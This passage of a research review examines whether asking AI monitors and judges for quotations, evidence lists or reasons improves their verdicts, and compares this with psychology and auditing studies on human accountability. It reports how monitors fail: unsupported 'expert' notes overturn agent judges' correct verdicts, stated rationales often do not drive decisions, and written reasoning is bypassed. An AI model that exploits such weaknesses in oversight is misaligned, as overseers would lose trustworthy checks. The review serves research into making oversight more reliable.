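McAleese and colleagues then made the length adjustable. They forced the model to keep starting new quotations, generated 28 critiques of each program, and kept the one with the highest value of

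quality score + λ × number of quoted passages

A second model, trained to predict human ratings, produced the quality score. Raising λ favoured longer critiques, which were more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. In effect, λ sets the threshold for mentioning a problem. An operator who asks a monitor for "at least five quotations" also sets that threshold, without having measured where it lies.

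Even with a small error rate per claim, a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include an invented problem. If each claim independently had a hypothetical 10% chance of being invented, a critique with two claims would contain at least one invented problem 19% of the time, and a critique with five claims would do so 41% of the time. The real increase may be steeper, because a critic that has already listed the obvious problems has only weaker ones left.

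When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or change its comments, the edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own and contained fewer spurious problems. In signal detection terms, this editing improved sensitivity, whereas changing λ moves the criterion.

The low false alarm rates in Farrag's code review experiment suggest that newer models invent fewer problems, at least in short programs. But Farrag did not vary how many problems a reviewer had to list, so a model asked for five might still pad its list when the program has only one bug.

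### Fact checking with and without a list of evidence

The most useful direct comparison comes from *Cherry-pick Override*, a fact-checking paper in which four AI judges read a claim along with evidence that human annotators had collected. They labeled the claim as supported, refuted, conflicting (with material evidence on both sides) or lacking enough evidence. In the ordinary format, a judge wrote some reasoning and then its label. In the evidence-first format, it first responded to a separate request to list the evidence for and against the claim. It then received those lists with the claim and the original evidence, and chose a label under the same instructions as in the ordinary format. The judges ran with their built-in reasoning off or at a minimum where possible, so hidden reasoning should have interfered with the comparison less than it does with many current models.

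The table treats conflicting evidence as the problem to be detected. The detection rate is the share of claims with conflicting evidence on which the judge avoided a one-sided label, and the false alarm rate is the share of one-sided claims that it called conflicting. The changes in d′ and c are calculated from these rates.

| Judge | Detection, no list | Detection, list first | False alarms, no list | False alarms, list first | Change in d′ | Change in c |
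|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.7% | 82.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8% | 77.9% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.7% | 61.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | +0.1 | +0.2 |

GPT-5.6 Terra caught 17 more conflicting claims but also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. It used the "conflicting" label more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of claim apart, as one would expect if asking a judge for evidence on both sides leads it to find some on both sides. Only gpt-oss-120b shows a fairly clear gain, catching 14 more conflicting claims with no more false alarms.

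These figures are rough. There were only about 150 conflicting and 100 one-sided claims, and the detection rate counts "not enough evidence" as a detection when the claim is conflicting. The labels are also uncertain. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims. One thought three should be labelled conflicting and the other thought two should, but they agreed on none. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the lists. When the prompt briefly glossed the four labels instead of defining "conflicting" in detail, all four judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

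Requiring evidence also made a small difference in grading. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a judge fills in a checklist and cites passages for its answers, and a program checks the citations where it can. They tested it on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the evidence step lowered agreement with human scores on all four, for example from 0.40 to 0.37 on the summaries. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. None of the drops is large compared with its sampling error, but it is mildly encouraging that they all go the same way.

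Separating quotation from scoring can improve detection, as the AI safety research group Aether found.

Neither comparison tested hallucination detection or content moderation directly. The closest result for harmful text comes from Chegini and colleagues, whose monitor detected less when it reasoned. Listing reasons for both verdicts recovered only a little of that loss. Moderation prompts that ask only for harmful passages could well do worse than a two-sided list, because they collect only evidence for flagging.

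### Judges that inspect the evidence themselves

Some judges can gather evidence as well as quote the text they are given. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full log of an AI agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and open files. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and automatic tests determined the correct verdict.

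The researchers first ran each judge three times on a case and took the majority verdict. Then they added a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The sentence gave no evidence, but it led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge counted the rows and confirmed that all 200 were there, but still failed the agent.

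Brown and colleagues had three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and classify what had gone wrong. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges. In 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had investigated much as before and written down the correct conclusion, but then gave the verdict in the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented support for the note or stopped investigating early. The percentages are approximate because they depend on how the models read long logs.

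The Claude judges' verdicts also flipped more often on cases they investigated for longer. Further investigation may give a judge more material for justifying the note. But harder cases probably take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt, which could produce the same pattern.

A demand for evidence helped very little. Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 work out each task's requirements, cite a specific observation for each requirement, and pass the work only if every requirement had one. The table shows how often the note changed the verdict under these instructions, alongside the effect of a single line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and to reach its own conclusion.

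| Instruction | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Cite evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Do not defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |

The note sometimes helped, because it also contradicted the judge when the judge was wrong. If a judge were right in 80 of 100 cases before seeing the note, the note would make about 14 correct verdicts wrong and 6 wrong verdicts correct. With the citation rule, those numbers would be 13 and 4, so the judge would do no better than without the rule. With the warning about earlier reviews, they would be 4 and 2. This judge would do much better with the warning, although Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing exactly what kind of note to expect.

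The citation rule may have had a weak effect partly because it required evidence to pass the work but not to fail it. A judge that leaned towards failing the work could mark a requirement as unverified, and on four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Brown and colleagues also tried a check that reversed any failing verdict without a specific observed fault, and it too lowered the share of overturned verdicts only to 16%.

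### Did the evidence decide the verdict?

An accurate quotation isn't necessarily relevant, and even a relevant one may not have decided the verdict. In the library example, "closes at 6 p.m." is accurate because the summary contains those words, and relevant because the notice gives a different time. It is harder to tell whether it decided the verdict. If an earlier reviewer had called the summary misleading, the monitor might have flagged it for that reason and quoted the closing time in support, and the flag would look the same to a moderator.

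Making a judge write down counterevidence doesn't guarantee that its verdict will reflect it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims after listing evidence for and against each claim. In 18 of those cases, its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. The judges may have considered that evidence and found it weak, so these results don't prove that they ignored their lists.

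Researchers can test whether the written reasons affect the verdict by changing the reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes. Devasier's experiment with fixed justifications showed that written reasons can influence a verdict, but it did not show how much a model relies on reasons it has written itself.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, intervened inside the model instead. As a model reads its own reasoning, it computes a set of internal values at each token. The researchers replaced these values with ones from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. Call this drop D. As a control, they made the same replacement at an equal number of tokens outside the reasoning, which gave a drop C. They then calculated

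influence of the reasoning = (D − C) / (D + C)

and counted negative results as zero. If D is 3 and C is 1, the influence is 0.5. If disturbing the reasoning does no more damage than disturbing other text, it is 0.

The influence was 0 on both general questions, between 0 and 0.13 on three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.37 and 0.56 on three logic problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the written reasoning. Their evidence is thin because the model had only half a billion parameters and was tested on eight items, none of which asked for a monitor's verdict. Even before the intervention, the model gave each fixed answer a probability below one in 200,000. The test tracked answers that the model would almost never have written, so a score of 0 does not show that its actual answer would have stayed the same.

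Changing the case is more practical for an operator. In the library example, the operator would correct the closing time in the summary and run the monitor again. If the monitor still flags the summary, something other than the quoted error is enough to cause a flag, perhaps the missing exception or the earlier reviewer's opinion.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to models that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and asked again. Six versions of ordinary language-model matchers changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A model could fail this test even if the reason it gave was real, because it may have named only one of several. But one matcher that had been told to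 list every change the patient would need still changed its decision in only 57.7% of cases.

A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid. If none of the invalid edits changed a decision, the best matcher would have changed its decision on about 81% of the valid ones, and the worst on about 33%. Even on this generous assumption, the matchers' stated reasons were often not why they excluded the patient.

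The same work presents a system called VERDICT, which is designed so that the decision follows from the reasons. Language models translate the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a program called a solver works out whether the patient meets the rules. The solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. If the record doesn't mention a fact, such as a laboratory result, the system lists its assumptions.

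Changing the facts that VERDICT identifies always reverses the decision in the logical version of a case. This may not hold for the original documents, because the models can mistranslate them. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT's decisions differed from the official labels on 59 of 363 cases. Translation errors caused 10 of these differences, and assumptions about missing facts caused 31. VERDICT was still more accurate than the other systems tested with the same model, so the extra structure did not make it less accurate. The method suits rules that people can state precisely, such as an age limit. It would be much harder to apply to a forum's policy on threats, where the main difficulty is deciding what a post means.

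## How expecting to justify a judgment changes people's thoroughness

People who know they will have to explain a judgment can start preparing while they are still deciding. The demand for an explanation may therefore change their verdict even if the explanation comes afterwards. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability". *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* gives the usual definition, from Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, as an implicit or explicit expectation that one may have to justify one's actions to others.

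Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, told the journalist Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of it do not improve judgment.

### The conditions that help

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgment, and has a legitimate reason for asking.

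Suppose a human moderator at the tenants' forum has to decide whether to flag the post about paying the landlord a visit. If she knows that her supervisor wants every hint of violence removed, the easy choice is to flag it. If she doesn't know what her supervisor thinks, she has to be ready to defend herself against ignoring a threat or removing a call for volunteers, so she has a reason to consider both readings. If she has already flagged the post when her supervisor asks why, she will probably look for reasons that support her decision.

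Tetlock calls these responses conformity, preemptive self-criticism and defensive bolstering. An organisation that asks people to justify their decisions is usually hoping only for preemptive self-criticism.

### Knowing before seeing the evidence

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people reviewed the evidence from a murder trial and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first, a bias called the primacy effect. The effect disappeared among people who expected to justify their judgment, and they also remembered the evidence better. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, the benefit appeared only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would be accountable.

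Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same thing in a task with right answers. They showed people real test-takers' answers to 16 personality test questions and asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to 16 more. Some people believed their predictions were anonymous. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their predictions.

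Tetlock and Kim compared the people who knew from the start with the anonymous participants and the people who found out after seeing the answers. Those who knew from the start formed more complex impressions of the test-takers and made more accurate predictions, and their confidence was closer to what their accuracy warranted.

People who are warned late can still reconsider before they answer, but the late warning didn't help. Expecting to justify a judgment therefore probably changes how people take in the evidence, rather than making them check their conclusion at the end. Tetlock and Kim's analysis fits this, because the more complex impressions accounted for the gains in accuracy and confidence. But they did not vary the complexity of impressions directly, so something else that changed with it could have been responsible.

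### Writing down thoughts before or after taking a stand

People can see the evidence at one time and commit to a position at another. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) studied commitment by asking 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people believed that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this participant's views, some knew that the participant was consistently liberal, and some knew that the participant was consistently conservative.

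Everyone had this information from the start. Some people then wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, while others rated the policies first.

Scorers graded the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3, and someone who worked out when each consideration should prevail scored 5. The table shows the average complexity and the average attitude, which is also rated from 1 to 7, with higher numbers being more liberal.

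| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, rating first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote down their thoughts first, expecting to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know raised the complexity of those thoughts by half a point. That is nearly 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic), a large effect compared with the differences between people. The thoughts were still fairly simple, about midway between a one-sided argument and one that acknowledges two sides.

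When people rated the policies before writing down their thoughts, expecting to justify their views lowered the complexity of those thoughts by a quarter of a point. Commitment alone didn't lower complexity, since anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they wrote them before or after the ratings. People became more one-sided when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it.

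The people who knew their audience's views tended to move towards them, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before rating their attitudes. In that order, the average attitudes of those facing a liberal and those facing a conservative were 1.12 points apart, compared with 0.04 when people rated first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity in either order, because they assumed it took little thinking. Time to think seems to have let people move towards the audience's position. Writing thoughts first also produced the most self-criticism among people who did not know their audience's views.

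These issues have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether more complex thinking was more accurate. Thoughts written after a rating also don't show how the person arrived at it. Someone may weigh both sides, choose one, and then write down only the case for it. So if a reviewer gives a verdict first and then a one-sided explanation, the explanation is poor evidence that the decision was one-sided.

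Professionals can conform as well. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

Defensive bolstering can do harm when the original decision was bad. *Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009), a law review article about prosecutors, describes an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw on administrators whose policy was failing. Those with insecure jobs and a sceptical board of directors were the most likely to commit more resources to the policy.

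### Answering for the procedure or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for how it turns out (outcome accountability). O'Brien recommends process accountability, partly because of a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, in which people held accountable for their procedure made more accurate judgments than people held accountable for their decisions. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but gives no guidance.

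O'Brien argues that people control their procedure but not the result, so answering for procedure is less stressful and leaves them calmer when they examine the evidence. They also have less reason to stick to a position they have already taken. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who answered for outcomes adamantly defended their earlier decisions, while people who answered for their process evaluated the alternatives more thoroughly.

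Process accountability can also restrain self-interest. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which people made simulated investments for a client. People who expected to explain how they had decided chose fewer investments that could profit themselves at the client's expense than people who expected to explain the likely outcome.

The largest experiment on the question found the opposite. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over ten months, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or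 both equally.

All of these forecasters had the same training in good practice. In the process group, half of each person's score came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from how useful forecasters outside the experiment rated the person's written explanations.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives 75% to the right one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and one who gives 50% to each scores 0.5. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column below is calculated from their scores and shows what probability a forecaster would have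 to give the right answer every time to earn each score on two-answer questions.

| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The accuracy group outperformed the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear difference. Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones.

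This suggests that the forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy learned more from their results. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn. The tournament was also unusually good for learning, because its questions had clear answers and forecasters received several accuracy scores a month. A forum moderator seldom finds out whether a post she let through led to violence, so the earlier experiments may be a better guide to work like hers.

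Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each kind of accountability, and that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. Their result therefore doesn't show that every kind of process accountability is worse. A better Brier score can also mean either that forecasters got better at telling which events would happen, or that their probabilities more closely matched how often such events happen in general.

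The forecasters who weren't held accountable are a poor comparison group because the researchers recruited them through press coverage, set fewer entry requirements for them, and gave them no training or feedback. The lack of training probably didn't matter, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones. But the lack of feedback may have mattered a great deal. We therefore can't attribute the difference between the unaccountable group's 0.411 and the other scores to accountability alone, although Chang and colleagues interpret it as a benefit of accountability.

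The one clear advantage of process accountability was that it produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of encounters with explanations from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per change was about the same for each group's explanations. So an explanation can help its readers even when requiring it doesn't help the writer.

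People can also game both outcome and process accountability. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which is about intelligence agencies, mentions division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. To make earnings rise, the managers shifted shipment dates and paid for services early, at a cost to the company. Process rules can become rituals that mainly deflect outside questions.

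Outcome accountability promotes accuracy only if people are judged on accuracy. O'Brien notes that some prosecutors' offices require a report explaining every acquittal but none explaining a conviction. These offices hold prosecutors accountable for winning convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty.

### Expecting to justify, writing reasons and trying to be right

A person asked to justify a judgment usually expects to face somebody, has to put reasons into words, and may infer that this judgment matters more than others. Tetlock and colleagues review evidence that these factors have different effects. For example, making a task seem more important increased overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it.

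Expecting to communicate a judgment can also affect people differently from expecting to justify it. People often attribute behaviour to character and overlook the situation, as when they assume that a student who was told to argue for a policy must support it. According to Tetlock and colleagues, people made this mistake more when they expected to pass on their impressions to somebody who knew nothing about the subject, and less when they expected to justify their views. The improvement seems to come from expecting a challenge from somebody who may know better.

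Even the experiments on expecting to justify a judgment put other pressures on participants. Tetlock and colleagues told people that their conversation would be recorded, because earlier participants had not believed they would have to account for themselves without this. The accountable participants also had to sign their names. They felt more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), though they also reported having more fun.

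None of this isolates the effect of writing. Everyone in the 1989 experiment wrote down their thoughts, either before or after making a judgment, so there was no comparison group that wrote nothing.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) tested the demand for reasons more directly by having people justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. People learned to estimate a value from several cues, as one might estimate a flat's rent from its size and location. In one experiment, the value depended on multiplying the cues. The researchers expected people to rely on remembering similar cases, and thought that having to justify their judgments might disrupt this. In the other, the value depended on adding the cues, and the researchers expected that having to justify their judgments would help people weigh them.

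Neither prediction came true. Having to justify their judgments changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used. It only made them less confident on the trials where they gave a justification. A reviewer who sounds more cautious after giving reasons may therefore be no more likely to be right.

Ruscio (2000) also found that accountability had no relation to accuracy when 112 people made clinical predictions, though under some conditions it improved how well their confidence matched their performance. Tetlock and Kim found improvements in both, and the different tasks may explain the different results. Close attention to a test-taker's answers can reveal a pattern that a quick reader misses. More thought helps less if the available information predicts little, or if people have already learned the best way to combine it.

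The evidence is unsettled, and later writers have drawn different lessons from the same early experiment. In 1983, Roger Hagafors and Berndt Brehmer tested whether having to justify a judgment changes the process behind it. O'Brien cites their work as evidence that accountable people think in a more complex way. Tetlock and Mellers cite it as evidence that accountability makes people better at judging which things vary together. Chang and colleagues list it among the research behind the worry that answering for outcomes lowers the quality of decisions.

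### People who supervise automated aids

A moderator who checks an AI monitor's flags is supervising an automated aid, and psychologists have studied this kind of work in aircraft cockpits. People who rely on such aids make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it. At the forum, a moderator would make an omission error by overlooking a threat that the monitor had passed, and a commission error by deleting a harmless post because the monitor had flagged it.

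In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for this bias in two groups of people and reported that it helped those who saw themselves as accountable. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots in simulated flights, imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance.

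Mosier and colleagues then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, and found that those with an internal sense of accountability did better. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more. The experimenters' demand may have failed because pilots already answer for their flights every working day. Telling experienced moderators that they are accountable may add little for the same reason.

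Whether supervisors answer for outcomes or for process may matter here too. Chang and colleagues describe a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which pilots accountable for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than pilots accountable for process. A checklist is of little use when the aid fails in a way that the checklist's writers did not foresee.

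### Courts that must give reasons

Of all professionals, judges have the most formal duty to give reasons. The European Court of Human Rights holds that a reasoned decision shows the parties that the court has heard them, and makes appeals and public scrutiny possible. Reasons can serve both purposes even if they did not improve the decision.

*A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* compares the rules for holding defendants in custody before trial. In England and Wales, a court that refuses bail must record its reasons and give them to the defendant. In the Netherlands, a court must justify its decision whether it accepts or rejects the prosecutor's request for custody. The paper concludes that in both places giving reasons does not guarantee unbiased or consistent decisions, and notes complaints that courts often explain their reasoning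 poorly.

In principle, the courts meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Judges know from the start that they must give reasons, and an appeal court is a well-informed audience with the right to ask for them. But a legal duty to give reasons doesn't stop a judge from deciding on custody first and writing the reasons afterwards, as the people who rated policies first did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment.

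## How expecting to justify a judgment makes people stricter or more biased

People who expect to justify a judgment tend to use more of the available information. This helps when they would otherwise overlook something important, but can do harm when most of the information is useless. Accountability can also make people stricter, so they flag more without getting better at recognising problems.

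### Irrelevant facts and a student's grades

Suppose a student called Robert studies 31 hours a week. Most people predict that he gets good grades. If they also learn that he is cheerful and plays tennis a few times a month, they predict something closer to average, although neither fact has much to do with grades. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether accountability makes the dilution effect larger. They asked 160 students to predict Robert's grade point average, and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they had no useful information. Half learned that Robert studied 31 hours a week, and the other half learned that he studied 3. Some received only this fact. Others also received irrelevant facts, facts supporting the same conclusion (for example,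 that the hard worker finds his courses interesting), or facts supporting the opposite one. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each irrelevant fact useless for the prediction.

Half of the students believed their answers were confidential. The others learned, before they saw any evidence, that the researchers would interview them on tape about the information they had used. Accountability usually helps when people learn about it early and don't know their audience's views, as they did here.

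The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0.

| Information about Robert | Confidential | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant facts moved answers about 45% of the way to the average among students who answered confidentially, and 82% of the way among those who expected an interview.

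Caution alone does not explain the accountable students' predictions. When they knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions were as extreme as the other students', and when they had additional relevant facts, their predictions were more extreme. But they gave irrelevant facts almost as much weight as contrary evidence (0.11 against 0.08). Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability led people to use more kinds of information without making them better at judging its usefulness.

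The students' written thoughts help explain why. One took Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which suggested poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third thought that playing sports showed energy, which would help Robert study. Among students who received irrelevant facts, accountability raised the average complexity of these thoughts from 1.50 to 2.10 on a seven-point scale, and students with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, more complex impressions were associated with greater accuracy.

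The same students also did a task closer to detection. They judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 where 6 meant as likely as anyone else. Adding irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury and an IQ of 110, moved the average judgment closer to the middle, from 2.35 points away to 1.45 among students who answered confidentially and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable students.

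Robert and the patient were invented, so there were no right answers and the experiment measured neither sensitivity nor the criterion. But the pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity, because irrelevant facts pushed high and low judgments towards each other, whereas a stricter criterion would push every judgment in the same direction. The irrelevant facts shrank the gap between the predictions for a 31-hour and a 3-hour Robert from 1.24 grade points to 0.22 among accountable students, and from 1.15 to 0.63 among the others (calculated from the averages above). A new threshold would undo the damage if every prediction had shrunk in the same proportion, since the ranking would be unchanged. That is unlikely, because different students read different meanings into the same facts.

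Tetlock and Boettger also defend the students. In conversation, people assume that whatever they are told is relevant, and an experimenter who mentions tennis presumably has a reason. The students had been told that the information might not be useful, but somebody about to be interviewed about it has an incentive to use it all. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the extra facts are absurd, as in Tetlock and Boettger's example of methane storms on Jupiter.

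### Auditors judging the risk of fraud

Auditors examine a company's accounts for errors and fraud, so their work resembles a monitor's more than predicting grades does. Irrelevant information affects their judgments, even though they read a lot of it and should be used to ignoring it. In *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, Perry (2015) had 149 auditors and other accounting professionals judge the risk that a client's accounts were wrong. Irrelevant information lowered the assessments that had started high and raised those that had started low.

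Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, tested whether accountability made this worse. According to Perry, auditors estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases, some of which mixed relevant and irrelevant information. One group believed their judgments were anonymous, while the other learned they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors.

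Irrelevant information lowered estimates of fraud risk in both groups. Accountability did not make this effect larger, but it did raise the estimates overall. Auditors call this "conservative", meaning that they assume more risk, so in the terms used for monitors, the accountable auditors were stricter.

Raising every estimate does not undo the dilution effect, although Perry describes accountability as working against it. In a made-up example, irrelevant facts lower a risky client's score from 70 to 60, and accountability then adds 10 points to every score. The risky client is back at 70, but a safe client has gone from 30 to 40, so the two are no easier to tell apart. A change in criterion would produce this kind of rise, but Hoffman and Patton did not measure the criterion directly, because that requires cases in which the right answer is known.

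Later work has not settled whether accountability increases dilution in auditors. In a 1997 experiment on unpaid customer bills, Steven Glover expected accountability to increase dilution but found no effect. Time pressure reduced dilution, perhaps because auditors in a hurry concentrated on the most important facts. In *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) found that accountability affected both how often internal auditors diluted their judgments and by how much. Whom the auditors reported to made no significant difference. The effect of accountability conflicts with the two earlier null findings, but it does not by itself confirm what Tetlock and Boettger found in students, because the published abstract does not give its direction.

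Experience may explain some of the disagreement. In a 1999 study by Sandra Shelton, irrelevant information swayed less experienced auditors but not managers and partners. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* reports that experience also mattered when the irrelevant fact was whether the client was likeable. Auditors rated fraud risk lower for likeable clients. Some learned before reading the case that they would have to explain their judgment, and others learned only when they recorded it. Early notice reduced the influence of likeability, but only among auditors who had assessed fraud risk before. The others may have tried just as hard but not known which facts to ignore.

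A checklist can also fail to direct attention to the right facts. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood had 140 mid-level auditors assess the risk of fraud at a textbook publisher, some with a list of warning signs. Irrelevant facts lowered the risk estimates more among those who used the list. Wood's explanation is that the list describes a typical fraudulent company, so auditors who use it treat any fact that doesn't match, even an irrelevant one, as reassuring.

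Wood also describes a 1989 experiment by Karen Pincus, which comes closer than the others to measuring sensitivity because it included one case with fraud and one without. Auditors who filled in a questionnaire about warning signs rated the fraudulent company as less risky than other auditors did, while the questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings of the honest company. The questionnaire therefore made the two companies look more alike to auditors. Because the experiment used only one case of each kind, the result may depend heavily on the particular companies.

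### How large an error has to be before it matters

Auditors also have to decide how large an error must be to matter to someone reading the accounts, a limit they call materiality. An auditor who sets it at $50,000 will object to errors that an auditor who sets it at $200,000 will let pass, so a lower limit is stricter, or more "conservative".

DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006), in *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, studied 160 auditors under four increasing levels of accountability: answering anonymously, expecting a review, having to justify their judgments, and expecting feedback. Those who had to justify their judgments or expected feedback made stricter judgments than those who were anonymous or expected only a review. Their judgments also varied less from one auditor to another, and they put in more effort.

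This is the most direct evidence that accountability moves a threshold, because the auditors were choosing one. The study did not measure sensitivity or the criterion c, which also depends on how errors and harmless differences are distributed. Auditors who agree more closely may be more accurate, or they may all be making the same cautious choice.

The shift may depend on the stage of the work. Etemadi and Jabari, in *The Role of Accountability in Auditors Judgment Quality*, repeated the design with 84 auditors. According to the paper's Persian abstract, more accountability made the auditors stricter when they evaluated the results of an audit, but not when they planned one. An auditor evaluating results has to accept or reject a specific error, and somebody might later criticise that decision.

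*Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* reports that accountable auditors moved towards their reviewer's preferences in loosely structured tasks, but not in structured ones. If reviewers usually prefer caution, some apparent strictness may be conformity, and people might become more lenient if they knew their reviewer disliked false alarms.

### Biases that more effort can remove

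In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, Kennedy (1993) proposed that whether accountability reduces a bias depends on what causes it. Accountability gives people a reason to try harder, so it should reduce biases that come from too little effort. But it should not reduce biases that come from the information itself, or from how people use it, because it doesn't change what they know or remember.

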